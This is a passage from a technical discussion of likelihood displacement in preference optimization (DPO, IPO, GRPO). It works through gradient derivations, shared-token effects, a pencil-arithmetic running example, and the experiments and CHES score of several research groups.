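This is never negative. Where the two responses have different tokens, each gradient usually has a negative entry where the other has its large positive one, and the contribution tends to be negative. The running example, with the remaining 0.1 at the divergence point on a third token, gives these totals:

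| Suffix tokens | ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ | ‖g⁺‖² | ‖g⁻‖² | Change, chosen | Change, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.44 | 0.26 | 0.86 | +0.70 | −1.30 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 3.74 | +0.16 | −3.46 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 4.70 | −0.02 | −4.18 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 0.86 | 10.46 | −1.10 | −8.50 |

Each suffix token adds 0.06 to the inner product, 0.015 to the squared norm of the chosen gradient, and 0.24 to the squared norm of the rejected gradient. The rejected gradient grows more because the model assigns the token a lower probability in the rejected solution. The confidence assumption therefore also gives a reason why the rejected gradient is often longer.

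The table leaves out the shared prefix. In this model, a prefix adds the same amount to all three quantities, so it enlarges the inner product without changing either response's update. It does change the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which researchers often report instead of the inner product. With 16 suffix tokens, the cosine is 0.34. If a prefix adds 5 to each column, the cosine rises to 0.76, while the chosen response still loses 0.02 units. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the inner product increases as two responses share more tokens. This is true of tokens on both sides of the divergence point, but in their model only the tokens after it contribute to the chosen response's loss of probability. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence of harm without the gradients' norms, because the chosen response loses probability when the cosine exceeds ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖.

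Measurements on chat data suggest that shared words align the gradients of real networks. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* finds that 69 token types, such as punctuation and common function words, account for 86% of the tokens shared within pairs of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chat responses. When the researchers left the terms for frequent tokens out of the two gradients, the average cosine between them fell at every DPO checkpoint measured. They don't claim that this removes entanglement in general, and a lower cosine does not show that the condition holds for more pairs, because the gradient norms change too.

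The condition does not always predict what happens in training. In experiments on short responses with a shared suffix, Yuan and colleagues saw the chosen log-probability fall although the measured gradients did not violate the condition. They suspect the first-order approximation was too loose. The formula also describes plain gradient descent on one pair, whereas a typical training run updates on batches and uses an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient. Words such as "The answer is" occur in thousands of solutions, so updates from other pairs can increase or offset the drop in a suffix token's log-probability.

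### When the model is not more confident after the correct number

The confidence assumption is intuitive. A corrupted solution stops making sense after the error because the suffix continues as if the right number were still there, and a model trained on coherent text should find that harder to predict. But this applies only to tokens that depend on the altered number. For a full stop or the word "answer", the model may be about equally confident in both contexts, in which case the derived effect does not occur.

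The model may even be more confident in the wrong context. If it would have written the wrong number, 38, four times out of five, it may predict the neutral words that follow less well after 36. Swapping the probabilities in the running example, so that v has probability 0.6 in the chosen context and 0.9 in the rejected one, turns a loss of 0.045 units into a gain of 0.18. The correct number also gains more at the divergence point when the model initially gives the wrong one a higher probability. By this argument, the pairs most at risk are those in which the model already favours the correct solution.

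The part of the assumption about the other tokens matters as well. It requires every competitor of v to be at least as probable after the wrong text as after the correct text, which is a strong requirement when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Suppose that after the correct number the model assigns probability 0.5 each to a full stop and a comma. After the wrong number, it assigns 0.4 to the full stop and 0.6 to the word "Wait", because it has detected the mistake. Both solutions continue with the full stop.

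The model is more confident of the full stop in the correct solution, and the update lowers the full stop's logit by 0.1. But it lowers the comma's logit by 0.5, and the comma was the only competitor in the correct solution, so the log-probability of the full stop there rises by 0.2. The direction of the change therefore depends on how the competitors' probabilities change, as well as on the model's greater confidence in v.

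### How far the two contexts share logits

Theorem 3's simplification is inconsistent if taken literally. If the two contexts had the same logits, they would also have the same probabilities, so s⁻ − s⁺ would be zero and the suffix would cancel just as the prefix does. If they had entirely separate logits, DPO would raise v in the chosen context and lower it in the rejected one, and neither update would affect the other. The result requires logits that differ in value but change together during training. A consistent version gives each context a fixed offset and adds the same learned logits to both.

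A transformer lies somewhere in between. Ren and Sutherland's one-step formula, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates, splits the effect of a training example on another prediction into three factors:

Δ log π = −η · A · K · G

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the context where the update originates. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a change in those logits affects the logits of the other context through their shared parameters. A converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the formula to whole sequences and applies it to DPO. The shared-logits simplification amounts to assuming that changes in logits transfer fully between the two versions of a suffix position and not at all between different positions.

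The effect of weaker coupling is easy to work out if a single number ρ describes it. Let an update have its full effect in its own context and ρ times that effect in the other. The log-probability of v in the chosen solution then changes by

‖e(v) − s⁺‖² − ρ⟨e(v) − s⁺, e(v) − s⁻⟩

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, this is 0.015 − 0.06ρ. Full coupling (ρ = 1) gives −0.045, as before. With ρ = 0.5, the loss is 0.015 units per token, so it takes 47 suffix tokens instead of 16 to outweigh a gain of 0.7. Below ρ = 0.25, the token gains probability. With equal competitors, this threshold is a/b, where a is one minus the token's probability in the chosen context and b is one minus its probability in the rejected context. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the threshold is 0.5.

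If only the last layer is trained and the two hidden states have the same length, the coupling ρ is their cosine similarity. At a neutral word, the hidden states may be similar despite one changed number a few tokens back, so ρ could be high there. At the 36 that opens the subtraction, the model predicts 36 in one solution and 38 in the other. Both predictions use the same output matrix, so the hidden states must differ. The coupling is therefore likely to be weakest where the confidence gap is largest, so the loss is limited by weak coupling at some tokens and by a small gap at others. A full transformer also trains its earlier layers, where similar hidden states do not guarantee similar gradients.

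Coupling between different positions, the source of drift in the prefix, can also add to the loss in the suffix or reduce it.

Neither the gain at the divergence point nor the loss in the suffix is guaranteed. In the one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues, which include the one with "No" and "Never", the chosen token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 in the pairs they list. If the correct number loses probability, the correct solution can become less likely without a long suffix, and the break-even length has no meaning for that pair.

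### Sampled pairs carry the error forward

The sampled pencil solution continues "38 − 7 = 31" after its mistake, and a model gives that continuation high probability once 38 is in its context. It can give "−", "7" and "=" probabilities as high as in the correct solution. If its next-token distribution is the same in both contexts at each of the nine matching suffix tokens, then s⁻ − s⁺ is zero and those tokens contribute nothing.

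At the other three positions, the solutions have different numbers. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to the number that fits the earlier text, 0.05 to the other solution's number and 0.05 to a third token. With shared logits, each correct number gains about 0.02 units. The correct solution gains 0.77 in total, compared with 0.16 for the corrupted pair in the running example. The DPO-Positive argument therefore implies that a consistent mistake is harmless, even though the two solutions look nearly identical.

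Longer sampled solutions rarely stay aligned. The same phrase or calculation often appears at different positions. Theorem 3 does not cover these matches, but they still contribute to ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that incorrect solutions usually contain correct arithmetic, which DPO penalizes along with the mistake. They score each rejected token by the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the chosen response. A large positive score means that lowering the token's probability would also lower the probability of the chosen response. They prefer this to matching tokens by their input embeddings, which ignore context. In their example, embedding matching treats a wrong operand "2" as shared because a correct 2 appears elsewhere in the chosen solution.

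Reinforcement learning on sampled solutions offers some evidence that this coupling matters. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several solutions to a problem and raises or lowers the probability of each according to its reward. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds, for mathematical reasoning with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, that penalizing incorrect solutions can lower the likelihood of correct ones or leave it almost unchanged. Reducing the penalty on the most harmful tokens in the incorrect solutions eased the problem. The effect occurred in solutions the model sampled itself, without an artificial suffix, though GRPO weights its samples differently from DPO.

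Sampling can also produce near-identical answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a correct answer, "North Queensland Cowboys", and an incorrect one that stops after "North Queensland". The paper attributes the problem to the penalty on the almost identical tokens of the two responses. Any tokens before the first difference would cancel in DPO, but they need not in GRPO, because correct and incorrect responses can have weights of different sizes. In the paper's other case, the incorrect response opens with a long, improbable passage that drifts into nonsense. Improbable tokens have large gradients, and a long response adds up many of them, so the incorrect response's gradient dominates even without a close textual match.

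Lowering the probability of a token that is already improbable also concentrates probability on the tokens that the model already favours, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. The effect grows as DPO makes the rejected response less likely. Suppose the model gives a common but wrong continuation probability 0.8, the correct one 0.19 and the rejected token 0.01. With free logits, penalizing the rejected token raises the other two logits by 0.8 and 0.19 units. The wrong continuation becomes more likely, and the log-probability of the correct one falls by 0.48 units, although the rejected response doesn't contain that token at this position. If the same choice comes up in a similar context in the correct solution, part of this decrease carries over.

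## Controlled experiments with constructed pairs

The derivations don't settle the size, and sometimes the direction, of several effects, because both depend on how strongly a real network couples one prediction to another. Researchers can measure this by constructing pairs with controlled shared text. Two groups did so in October 2024 using replies of at most a few words, and their results seem to conflict in the simplest case, single-token replies.

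### Sentiment labels with and without a suffix

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, to judge whether tweets are positive or negative. For a tweet such as "1 week to my Birthday!", the chosen reply gives the correct label and the rejected reply gives the opposite one. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on four datasets that differ only in the wording of the replies:

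| Format | Chosen reply | Shared words before the label | Shared words after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | 0 | 1 |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | 0 | 5 |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | 3 | 5 |

(In the paper's example of the last format, the chosen reply ends in "judgement" and the rejected one in "judgment". If the training data had the same inconsistency, these pairs differed in two places.)

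The chosen log-probability rose only with single-token replies. It fell with the short suffix and fell further with the long one, the order Theorem 3 predicts. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the chosen and rejected replies soon became negative for single tokens, but was positive for the short suffix and higher for the long one.

The comparison between the suffixes is confounded by length, because a longer suffix also makes the reply longer. If every token lost a little probability for some unrelated reason, the longer reply would still lose more in total. A better control would put the extra words before the label, as in "Based on my judgement, positive", where their terms cancel in the margin. The replies would then have the same length and differ only in the position of the shared words.

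For one pair in the fourth format, Yuan and colleagues compared the gradients token by token. The similarity was below zero between "positive" and "negative", much higher between identical tokens, and close to 1 for some of these. They conclude that the contrasting words help keep the chosen reply's probability from falling, while the identical words push it down. But "It has a" is a shared prefix, so its similarity must be exactly 1 and its gradients cancel. Only the words after the label can have the effect that Theorem 3 describes, and even there a high cosine similarity is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

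### Whether the suffix explains the fall

A suffix of one word is very short for this mechanism. In the previous section's notation, a and b are one minus the probability the model gives a suffix token after the correct and the wrong text. The token's loss in the chosen reply is at most 2a(b − a), which cannot exceed 0.5 units. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, so that the correct label gains 0.4 units. For the word "sentiment" to lose that much, its probability after the wrong label would have to be 11% or less. If the full stop counts as a second shared token, the limit rises to 37%. A model that has learned to answer in this format should give the next word a much higher probability than either limit.

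The labels also undermine the assumption that the model is more confident after the correct text. "Negative" is the wrong label for one tweet and the correct label for another, and "negative sentiment" is ordinary English in both cases. If the model's confidence in "sentiment" depends mainly on the label before it, the updates from positive and negative tweets largely cancel.

For both suffix formats, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen reply lost probability although the measured gradients did not violate the condition. They suspect that a loose approximation is the cause. Updates for other tweets may also have lowered the reply's probability, since the condition only covers a pair's effect on itself.

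*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence for such interference. It compares training on isolated pairs with training on a growing set of pairs. On isolated pairs, DPO moved the probabilities of both responses in the intended directions, and responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. With many pairs, the gradients from one pair also changed the probabilities of related responses in other pairs. The paper calls this "semantic spillover" and suggests it as a possible reason for likelihood displacement. Such interference would be hard to avoid in the sentiment data, where all replies use the same few words.

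So the experiment confirms that the chosen response's log-probability can fall when the two responses share a suffix, but it is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. It also doesn't show that the model became worse at the task, because Yuan and colleagues report log-probabilities and gradients for these runs, not how often the model labelled tweets correctly. A model could label more tweets correctly while becoming less likely to add "based on my judgement".

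### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO, each on a single prompt with one token as the chosen response and one as the rejected response. The responses therefore had no shared prefix or suffix, and there were no other training pairs. The prompts come from Persona, a dataset of statements that express character traits, and ask whether the model would say a given statement. Before DPO, the models had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts. Razin and colleagues picked each label at random from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" for statements that the model should reject, and from "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely" for the rest.

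DPO then ran for 100 steps with β = 0.1. For each pair of tokens, the group made ten runs with different prompts and kept those in which the loss fell at every step, which left between five and ten. The falls below are averages over these runs:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Change from the start to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | +0.18 |
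| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | – |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | +0.86 |

The third column gives the largest fall between any two steps, and the earlier step is often not the start of training. In OLMo's "Yes over No" runs, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 within five steps, so it started at 0.13 or lower. It peaked at 0.96 and then lost most of the gain. The last column comes from the paper's lists of the three tokens that gained most in each run. A dash means the chosen token was on the list in at most one run.

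In four of the six settings, the chosen token was therefore more probable after 100 steps than before training. Likelihood displacement is a fall in probability between the start and the end of training, so these four settings do not show it on average. They do show that a chosen token can lose a lot of probability while the loss keeps falling, so the result depends on when training stops. In an extreme example, the group skipped the supervised fine-tuning and trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" had risen by 0.88 after 5 steps. By step 25, " certain" had almost all the probability, but at step 100 the probability of "Sure" was 0.99 higher than before training.

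The best-known result, that training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it say "Yes", also depends on timing. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the top gainers in all eight runs. By step 25 it was no longer among them, and " no" had gained 0.90. At step 100, " no" and " No" had gained 0.40 and 0.44. The shift to the opposite meaning was therefore brief, and the probability then went to other spellings of the chosen answer, which are different tokens from "No" because they begin with a space.

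Most of the probability in the "Yes over No" runs also ended up on spelling variants. But in individual runs of "Sure over Yes" on Llama-3-8B, "Perhaps", "Maybe", "Never" or "No" gained between 0.11 and 0.34 in the first five steps. The preferred answer's probability also fell with IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. It again fell by 0.87 for "No over Never" on OLMo, while the other five falls were between 0.01 and 0.25.

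### The output-vector explanation

Razin and colleagues trace these falls to the output vectors, the tokens' rows in the output matrix. Write w⁺ and w⁻ for the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, p⁺ and p⁻ for their probabilities, and w̄ for the average of all output vectors weighted by probability. If the hidden state and the output matrix both learn, their formula for the rate at which the chosen token's log-probability changes is proportional to

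⟨w⁺ − w̄, w⁺ − w⁻⟩ + (1 − p⁺ + p⁻)‖h‖²

The first term comes from the hidden state h, which moves along w⁺ − w⁻ and can raise a third token more than the chosen one. The second term comes from the output matrix and is never negative. When h is frozen, as in Theorem 1, the second term is the whole effect.

A toy version of "No over Never" has two-dimensional vectors. The first coordinate separates affirmation from negation, and the second stands for some other feature, such as how common the word is as a one-word answer:

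| Token | Vector | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Never | (−1, −1) | 0.1 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 0.3 | +1 | +0.8 |

Both negative words have the same first coordinate, which carries their shared meaning, so it cancels out and their difference is (0, 1). The update therefore moves the hidden state only along the second coordinate, which distinguishes the two words and on which "Yes" scores highest. The table leaves out the second term of the formula, which would add 0.5‖h‖² to the change for "No". If ‖h‖² were above 0.4, "No" would gain. In a real network, the hidden state is not a free parameter and changes through the weights of many layers, so the formula does not determine which term is larger.

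The paper's theorem focuses on the inner product ⟨w⁺, w⁻⟩, and a larger inner product makes the chosen token's log-probability rise more slowly or fall faster. If w⁺ and w⁻ have the same length, their similarity can at most reduce the chosen token's gain to zero. For the log-probability to fall, there must be a third token that already has some probability and whose vector points along w⁺ − w⁻. If the chosen and rejected tokens share all the probability, the first term becomes p⁻‖w⁺ − w⁻‖², which is never negative, so the chosen token's log-probability can't fall no matter how similar the vectors are.

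Razin and colleagues split w⁺ − w⁻ into a part along w⁺ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs, so the hidden state can move far in directions that have little to do with the chosen token. This helps explain why unrelated or opposite words can gain, but it does not predict the size of the falls. For "No over Never" on Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part was about 20 times as long (3.14 against 0.16), yet this pair had the smallest fall of the six. For "Sure over Yes" on Llama-3-8B, the two parts were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67, and the fall was 0.59.

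### Why the single-token results differ

Theorem 1 assumes frozen hidden states, which makes it consistent with the observed falls in probability. This assumption doesn't explain why the two experiments differ, because Yuan and colleagues mention no frozen layers in their GPT-2 runs, where the probability of the chosen label still rose.

The meanings of the words don't explain it either. "Positive" and "Negative" are opposites, while "No" and "Never" are close in meaning, but the largest fall in the table is for "Yes over No", which is also a pair of opposites. According to Razin and colleagues, similarity affects where the probability goes. They report that when the chosen and rejected words are similar, it often shifts to words with the opposite meaning.

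Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement. The GPT-2 result describes the overall trend in the chosen log-probability, while the Persona table shows the largest drop at any point. If both had compared the first and last steps, four of the six Persona settings would have agreed with the GPT-2 result.

The number of plausible alternatives probably matters as well. The sentiment task has two labels, while the Persona task has several acceptable answers to the same prompt, so tokens other than the chosen and rejected ones start with more probability there. If "Positive" and "Negative" had all the probability between them, raising one would be the same as lowering the other, and their gradients would have a cosine similarity of exactly −1 in any network. In the GPT-2 runs, the cosine only became negative during training, so other tokens must have had some probability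 at the start. DPO then apparently moved the model towards the two-label case, in which the chosen label's probability rises whenever the rejected label's falls.

The GPT-2 runs also used many prompts, and Razin and colleagues analyze how this affects single-token pairs. The effect of one prompt's pair on another prompt is proportional to the inner product of their hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.8 and "Negative" 0.2 for a positive tweet. The coefficient for the effect on this tweet is +0.4 for every other positive tweet and −0.4 for every negative tweet. If all tweets had equally similar hidden states, the effects from a balanced dataset would cancel out. The correct label's probability rises if tweets with the same sentiment have more similar hidden states, as they should in a model that can do the task. With a single prompt,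 nothing ties the hidden state to such a distinction.

### From "No" and "Never" to 36 and 38

Neither group trained on numbers, so any conclusion about arithmetic has to be inferred from their results. "No" and "Never" have a normalized edit distance of 100%, so they are not at all similar by that measure, but they are similar in meaning and perhaps in their output vectors. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the papers that attribute displacement to similar pairs measured similarity in different ways, and for this pair the measures give nearly opposite results.

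Two numbers such as 36 and 38 probably have similar output vectors, since they appear in the same kinds of text. The formula suggests that this similarity is harmful only if the model also assigns probability to other tokens. In the running example, 36 has a probability of 0.6 and 38 has 0.3. Suppose that the remaining 0.1 belongs to a single token, that all three vectors have equal length, and that the third vector points along the difference between the other two, which is the worst case. Even without the protective term from the output matrix, 36 loses probability only if the vectors of 36 and 38 have a cosine similarity above 0.96. If the probabilities are instead 0.4 and 0.1, so that the third token has 0.5, a cosine similarity of about zero is enough.

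Training should therefore move probability towards the correct result when the model's probability is split mainly between the two results in the pair, but could move it towards some other number when it is spread over many. The latter is worse in arithmetic than in conversation, because "Yes" can lose probability to " Yes" without harm, while few outputs can harmlessly replace a number. Razin and colleagues note more generally that almost any displacement is catastrophic when only a few responses are correct.

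Arithmetic data also contains many pairs that contradict each other over individual tokens. The number 36 is correct in the pencil problem and will be the wrong answer in some other problem. Training on the second problem's pair lowers the probability of 36 in the pencil problem to the extent that the two problems have similar hidden states. For the Persona statements, Razin and colleagues found positive inner products between the hidden states of all prompts in all three models. Two calculations that both end in "=" may well have similar hidden states too, although a model that can multiply has to represent them differently somewhere.

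### What short replies cannot show

The harm could be larger or smaller with worked solutions than with these replies. Part of a corrupted solution's suffix depends on the altered number, whereas the sentiment suffix reads equally well after either label. The losses in the suffix may also be larger in GPT-2 small than in a large model, because a small model is probably less certain of routine words, and gradients are largest on tokens the model is uncertain of.

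The experiments also don't vary the number of edits or the position of the error within a solution of fixed length. The pencil problem supplies pairs for such a test. Changing the first 36 and changing the final 29 both give an edit distance of 1, but the first change leaves a suffix of 12 tokens and the second a suffix of one. If the suffix causes the harm, the first pair should lower the probability of the correct solution more. The two pairs should lower it about equally if the cause is the small edit distance itself. The sampled pencil solution, which has an edit distance of 4 and a coherent continuation, could serve as a third version.

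Such a test would need to record each token's log-probability during training, not just the total, and include runs on one pair as well as on thousands. Comparing the single-pair runs with the larger ones would separate a pair's effect on itself from the interference between pairs. Dutulescu and colleagues already compute something similar for their token weights, which use both the chosen response of the same pair and an average over the whole training set.

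## Measurements: does edit distance predict the harm?

If a small edit distance causes the harm, sorting a dataset by edit distance should put the harmful pairs at one end. Razin and colleagues tried this on two existing datasets of chat responses, and the sorting did not separate out the harmful pairs. Their test covers a much wider range of edit distances than the short constructed replies do, but it may contain few pairs like the pencil example.

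### Sorting chat pairs by edit distance

The group drew 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and also used AlpacaFarm, which has 9,691 pairs of responses that people compared. They ranked the pairs in each dataset by normalized edit distance and took five subsets of 512 pairs each: the closest pairs, the most distant ones, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then ran DPO on each subset separately with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and measured how the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

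Edit distance did not predict likelihood displacement. If it had, the chosen responses in the closest pairs would have lost the most log-probability, but the average chosen log-probability rose in almost every subset, and the few decreases were minor. A second measure of similarity, the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states, predicted it no better. Results were similar with IPO in place of DPO.

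The runs were short, with 16 updates from one pass through 512 pairs in batches of 32. In the derivation for a shared suffix, the losses may overtake the gain at the divergence point only after many updates, so a short run could end before that happens. But 16 updates were enough to produce large falls in the subsets that the group selected with its own measure.

### The CHES score

That measure is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

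CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

This looks like Yuan and colleagues' condition for a fall in the chosen log-probability, ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ > ‖g⁺‖², with hidden states in place of gradients. The two are closely related. In the output matrix, the inner product of the two gradients is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each term is the inner product of two hidden states multiplied by a coefficient,

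⟨e(v) − p, e(v′) − p′⟩

where v and v′ are the two tokens and p and p′ are the model's predictions at their positions. The coefficient measures how similar the two prediction errors are. On average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive across the models and datasets, so Razin and colleagues set them all to 1. Computing the score then takes only a forward pass over the data.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the model predicts the two tokens of a chosen response from the hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then H⁺ = (2, 1) and ‖H⁺‖² = 5. The table compares three possible rejected responses:

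| Hidden states of the rejected response | H⁻ | ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0), (1, −1), (1, 0), (1, −1) | (4, −2) | 6 | +1 | −0.5 |

A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen log-probability. On UltraFeedback, the five subsets came out in the predicted order for all three models. Chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the subsets with high scores and gained probability in those with low scores. For any one model, the five subsets would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times.

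### How much of the score is length

Despite its name, CHES does not measure similarity in the usual sense. Two identical responses score 0, as in the first row of the table, which is sensible because DPO has no gradient on such a pair. The rejected response in the last row scores higher, at +1, although its hidden states are less like those of the chosen response. It repeats the hidden states of the middle row, and the extra length alone raises the score from −2 to +1.

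Real hidden states behave much like this. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between them were positive, so nearly every additional rejected token raises the score. In the extreme case where all hidden states are the same vector h, the score depends only on the two lengths:

CHES = L⁺(L⁻ − L⁺)‖h‖²

Razin and colleagues report that the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. For Llama-3-8B, one of the ten lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token crab bisque recipe as the chosen response and a 16-token rejected response. The formula gives this pair a score of about −250,000‖h‖².

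One of the ten pairs with the highest CHES scores is an arithmetic problem whose two responses are far apart in edit distance. The problem is to find the price of two birdhouses when each takes 7 pieces of wood at $1.50 apiece and the seller wants a profit of $5.50 on each. The chosen response reaches the correct answer, $32, in 210 tokens. The rejected response takes 425 tokens, sets up proportions that make no sense and assumes that a birdhouse costs $5.50. The formula gives about +45,000‖h‖² for this pair. Turning 210 tokens into 425 takes at least 215 insertions, so the edit distance is at least about 51% of the longer response's length.

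A simple count of tokens might therefore have ranked the subsets almost as well as CHES did. Neither of the two measures that Razin and colleagues compared with CHES uses the difference in length between the responses, L⁻ − L⁺, and normalizing the edit distance removes much of the information about length. Including this difference as a third alternative would have made the comparison more informative. Length can still cause displacement, because a longer rejected response contributes more gradient terms, many of which may lower the probability of the chosen response.

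To filter data, the group uses a length-normalized version of the score, which divides the inner product by L⁺L⁻ and the squared norm by (L⁺)². The second and third rejected responses in the table then have the same score. The group tested this version on models it trained to refuse unsafe prompts. In over 70% of the preference pairs, both responses were already refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalized scores than mixed pairs, so the score partly reflects similarity in meaning.

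Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores, about 18 pairs, prevented the drop in refusals. But the average log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 27.7 nats, compared with 48.1 on the full dataset. For Gemma-2B-IT, the drops were 45.7 and 59.2 nats, respectively. The score was thus more useful for avoiding harmful behaviour than for stopping this fall in log-probability.

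### Pairs with a one-token error

The percentile test refutes edit distance as a general predictor of likelihood displacement in chat data, but it is much weaker evidence about corrupted solutions. A percentile gives only a pair's rank within the dataset, and the closest group contains 512 of the 5,000 pairs. Edit distances in Huang and Goyal's chat datasets averaged hundreds of tokens, so even this group may contain few pairs that differ by a handful of tokens.

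A few such pairs would also have little effect on the average. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 pairs differ by a single token, and all of them are in the closest subset. If each of their chosen responses lost 1 nat while the other 462 gained 0.5 nats, the subset's average would still rise by about 0.35 nats. Razin and colleagues accept that Pal's group showed displacement from small edit distances in controlled settings, and conclude only that edit distance is not indicative of displacement in more general ones.

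CHES is also a doubtful replacement for edit distance on corrupted pairs. The two pencil solutions have the same length, and the model predicts their first five tokens from identical hidden states. H⁺ and H⁻ differ only through the later positions, so the CHES score is probably close to 0. In a chat dataset with scores in the tens of thousands, the pair would rank somewhere near the middle.

Setting every coefficient to 1 also removes the two effects from the derivation. At the divergence point, both solutions have the same hidden state h, so that position's terms in the score are ‖h‖² − ‖h‖² = 0. In the running example, the actual coefficients are −0.44 and 0.26, which give −0.44‖h‖² − 0.26‖h‖² = −0.70‖h‖². This is the gain of the correct number.

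For the suffix, CHES can get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose a token has probability 0.9 in the chosen solution and 0.6 in the rejected one, and its two hidden states have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8. In units of ‖h‖², this position's own terms in CHES are 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which suggests that the token protects the chosen solution. With the actual coefficients of 0.06 and 0.015, the terms are 0.06 × 0.8 − 0.015 = 0.033, so the token harms the chosen solution. The sign is wrong because CHES doesn't account for the difference in confidence.

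The theorem behind the score assumes that the two responses start with different tokens. Razin and colleagues note that it extends to responses with a shared prefix if one replaces the terms for the first token with those for the first differing token. Even with this change, the score still simplifies the theorem's coefficients. A test on pairs of mathematical solutions would need to use the unsimplified coefficients, include edits of one to ten tokens, and hold the length difference fixed.

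### Measuring the effect of each wrong solution's tokens

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng et al., May 2025) applies the same coefficients to mathematics. It examines GRPO, which rewards correct samples and penalizes incorrect ones. If six of eight solutions to a problem are correct, each correct one has a weight of +0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73, so the weights sum to zero.

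The researchers sampled eight solutions per problem and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. For each problem, they reset the model to its starting parameters, made a single GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct solutions. The reset prevented updates on other problems from affecting the measurement, as they could in the GPT-2 sentiment runs. They tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH dataset, and DeepSeek-1.5B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

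With DeepSeek-1.5B, correct solutions became less likely for what the researchers call "a significant portion" of the problems. With the two Qwen models, the likelihood of correct solutions rose very little on many problems. The study shows these frequencies in bar charts and describes them in words, but doesn't give exact rates. The researchers call both outcomes "lazy likelihood displacement", a broader term than likelihood displacement because it includes correct solutions whose probability barely rises.

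To test whether the penalties were responsible, the researchers repeated the updates without penalizing incorrect solutions. On many of the problems with the smallest gains, the correct solutions then gained several times as much. But on some problems with Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, they gained less than with the penalties, so penalizing an incorrect solution can also help a correct one.

The incorrect solutions to the problems with the smallest gains were often nearly right. One gives 20 instead of 21 because of an error in the last step. Another gives the correct answer in the wrong format. A third reaches the correct answer, 770, several times but continues with repeated checks until it hits the length limit.

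The researchers then score each token of an incorrect solution. For every token in the correct solutions, they take the inner product of the two tokens' hidden states and multiply it by the pair's coefficient. The score is the sum of these products. A high positive score means that penalizing the token lowers the probability of the correct solutions through the output matrix. Pairs of matching tokens usually have positive coefficients, but the pair 36 and 38 at the divergence point has a coefficient of −0.44, so penalizing 38 there makes 36 more likely.

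One example problem is to count the odd primes below 30. The correct solution lists nine. The incorrect one stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it omits the prime 29 and counts eight. Tokens such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" have high scores in the incorrect solution, although none of them is part of the mistake. Like the sampled pencil pair, this sampled pair contains a small slip that carries forward. Both solutions begin with "To determine", but their wording soon diverges, so most of the shared words are at different positions, where edit distance may miss them.

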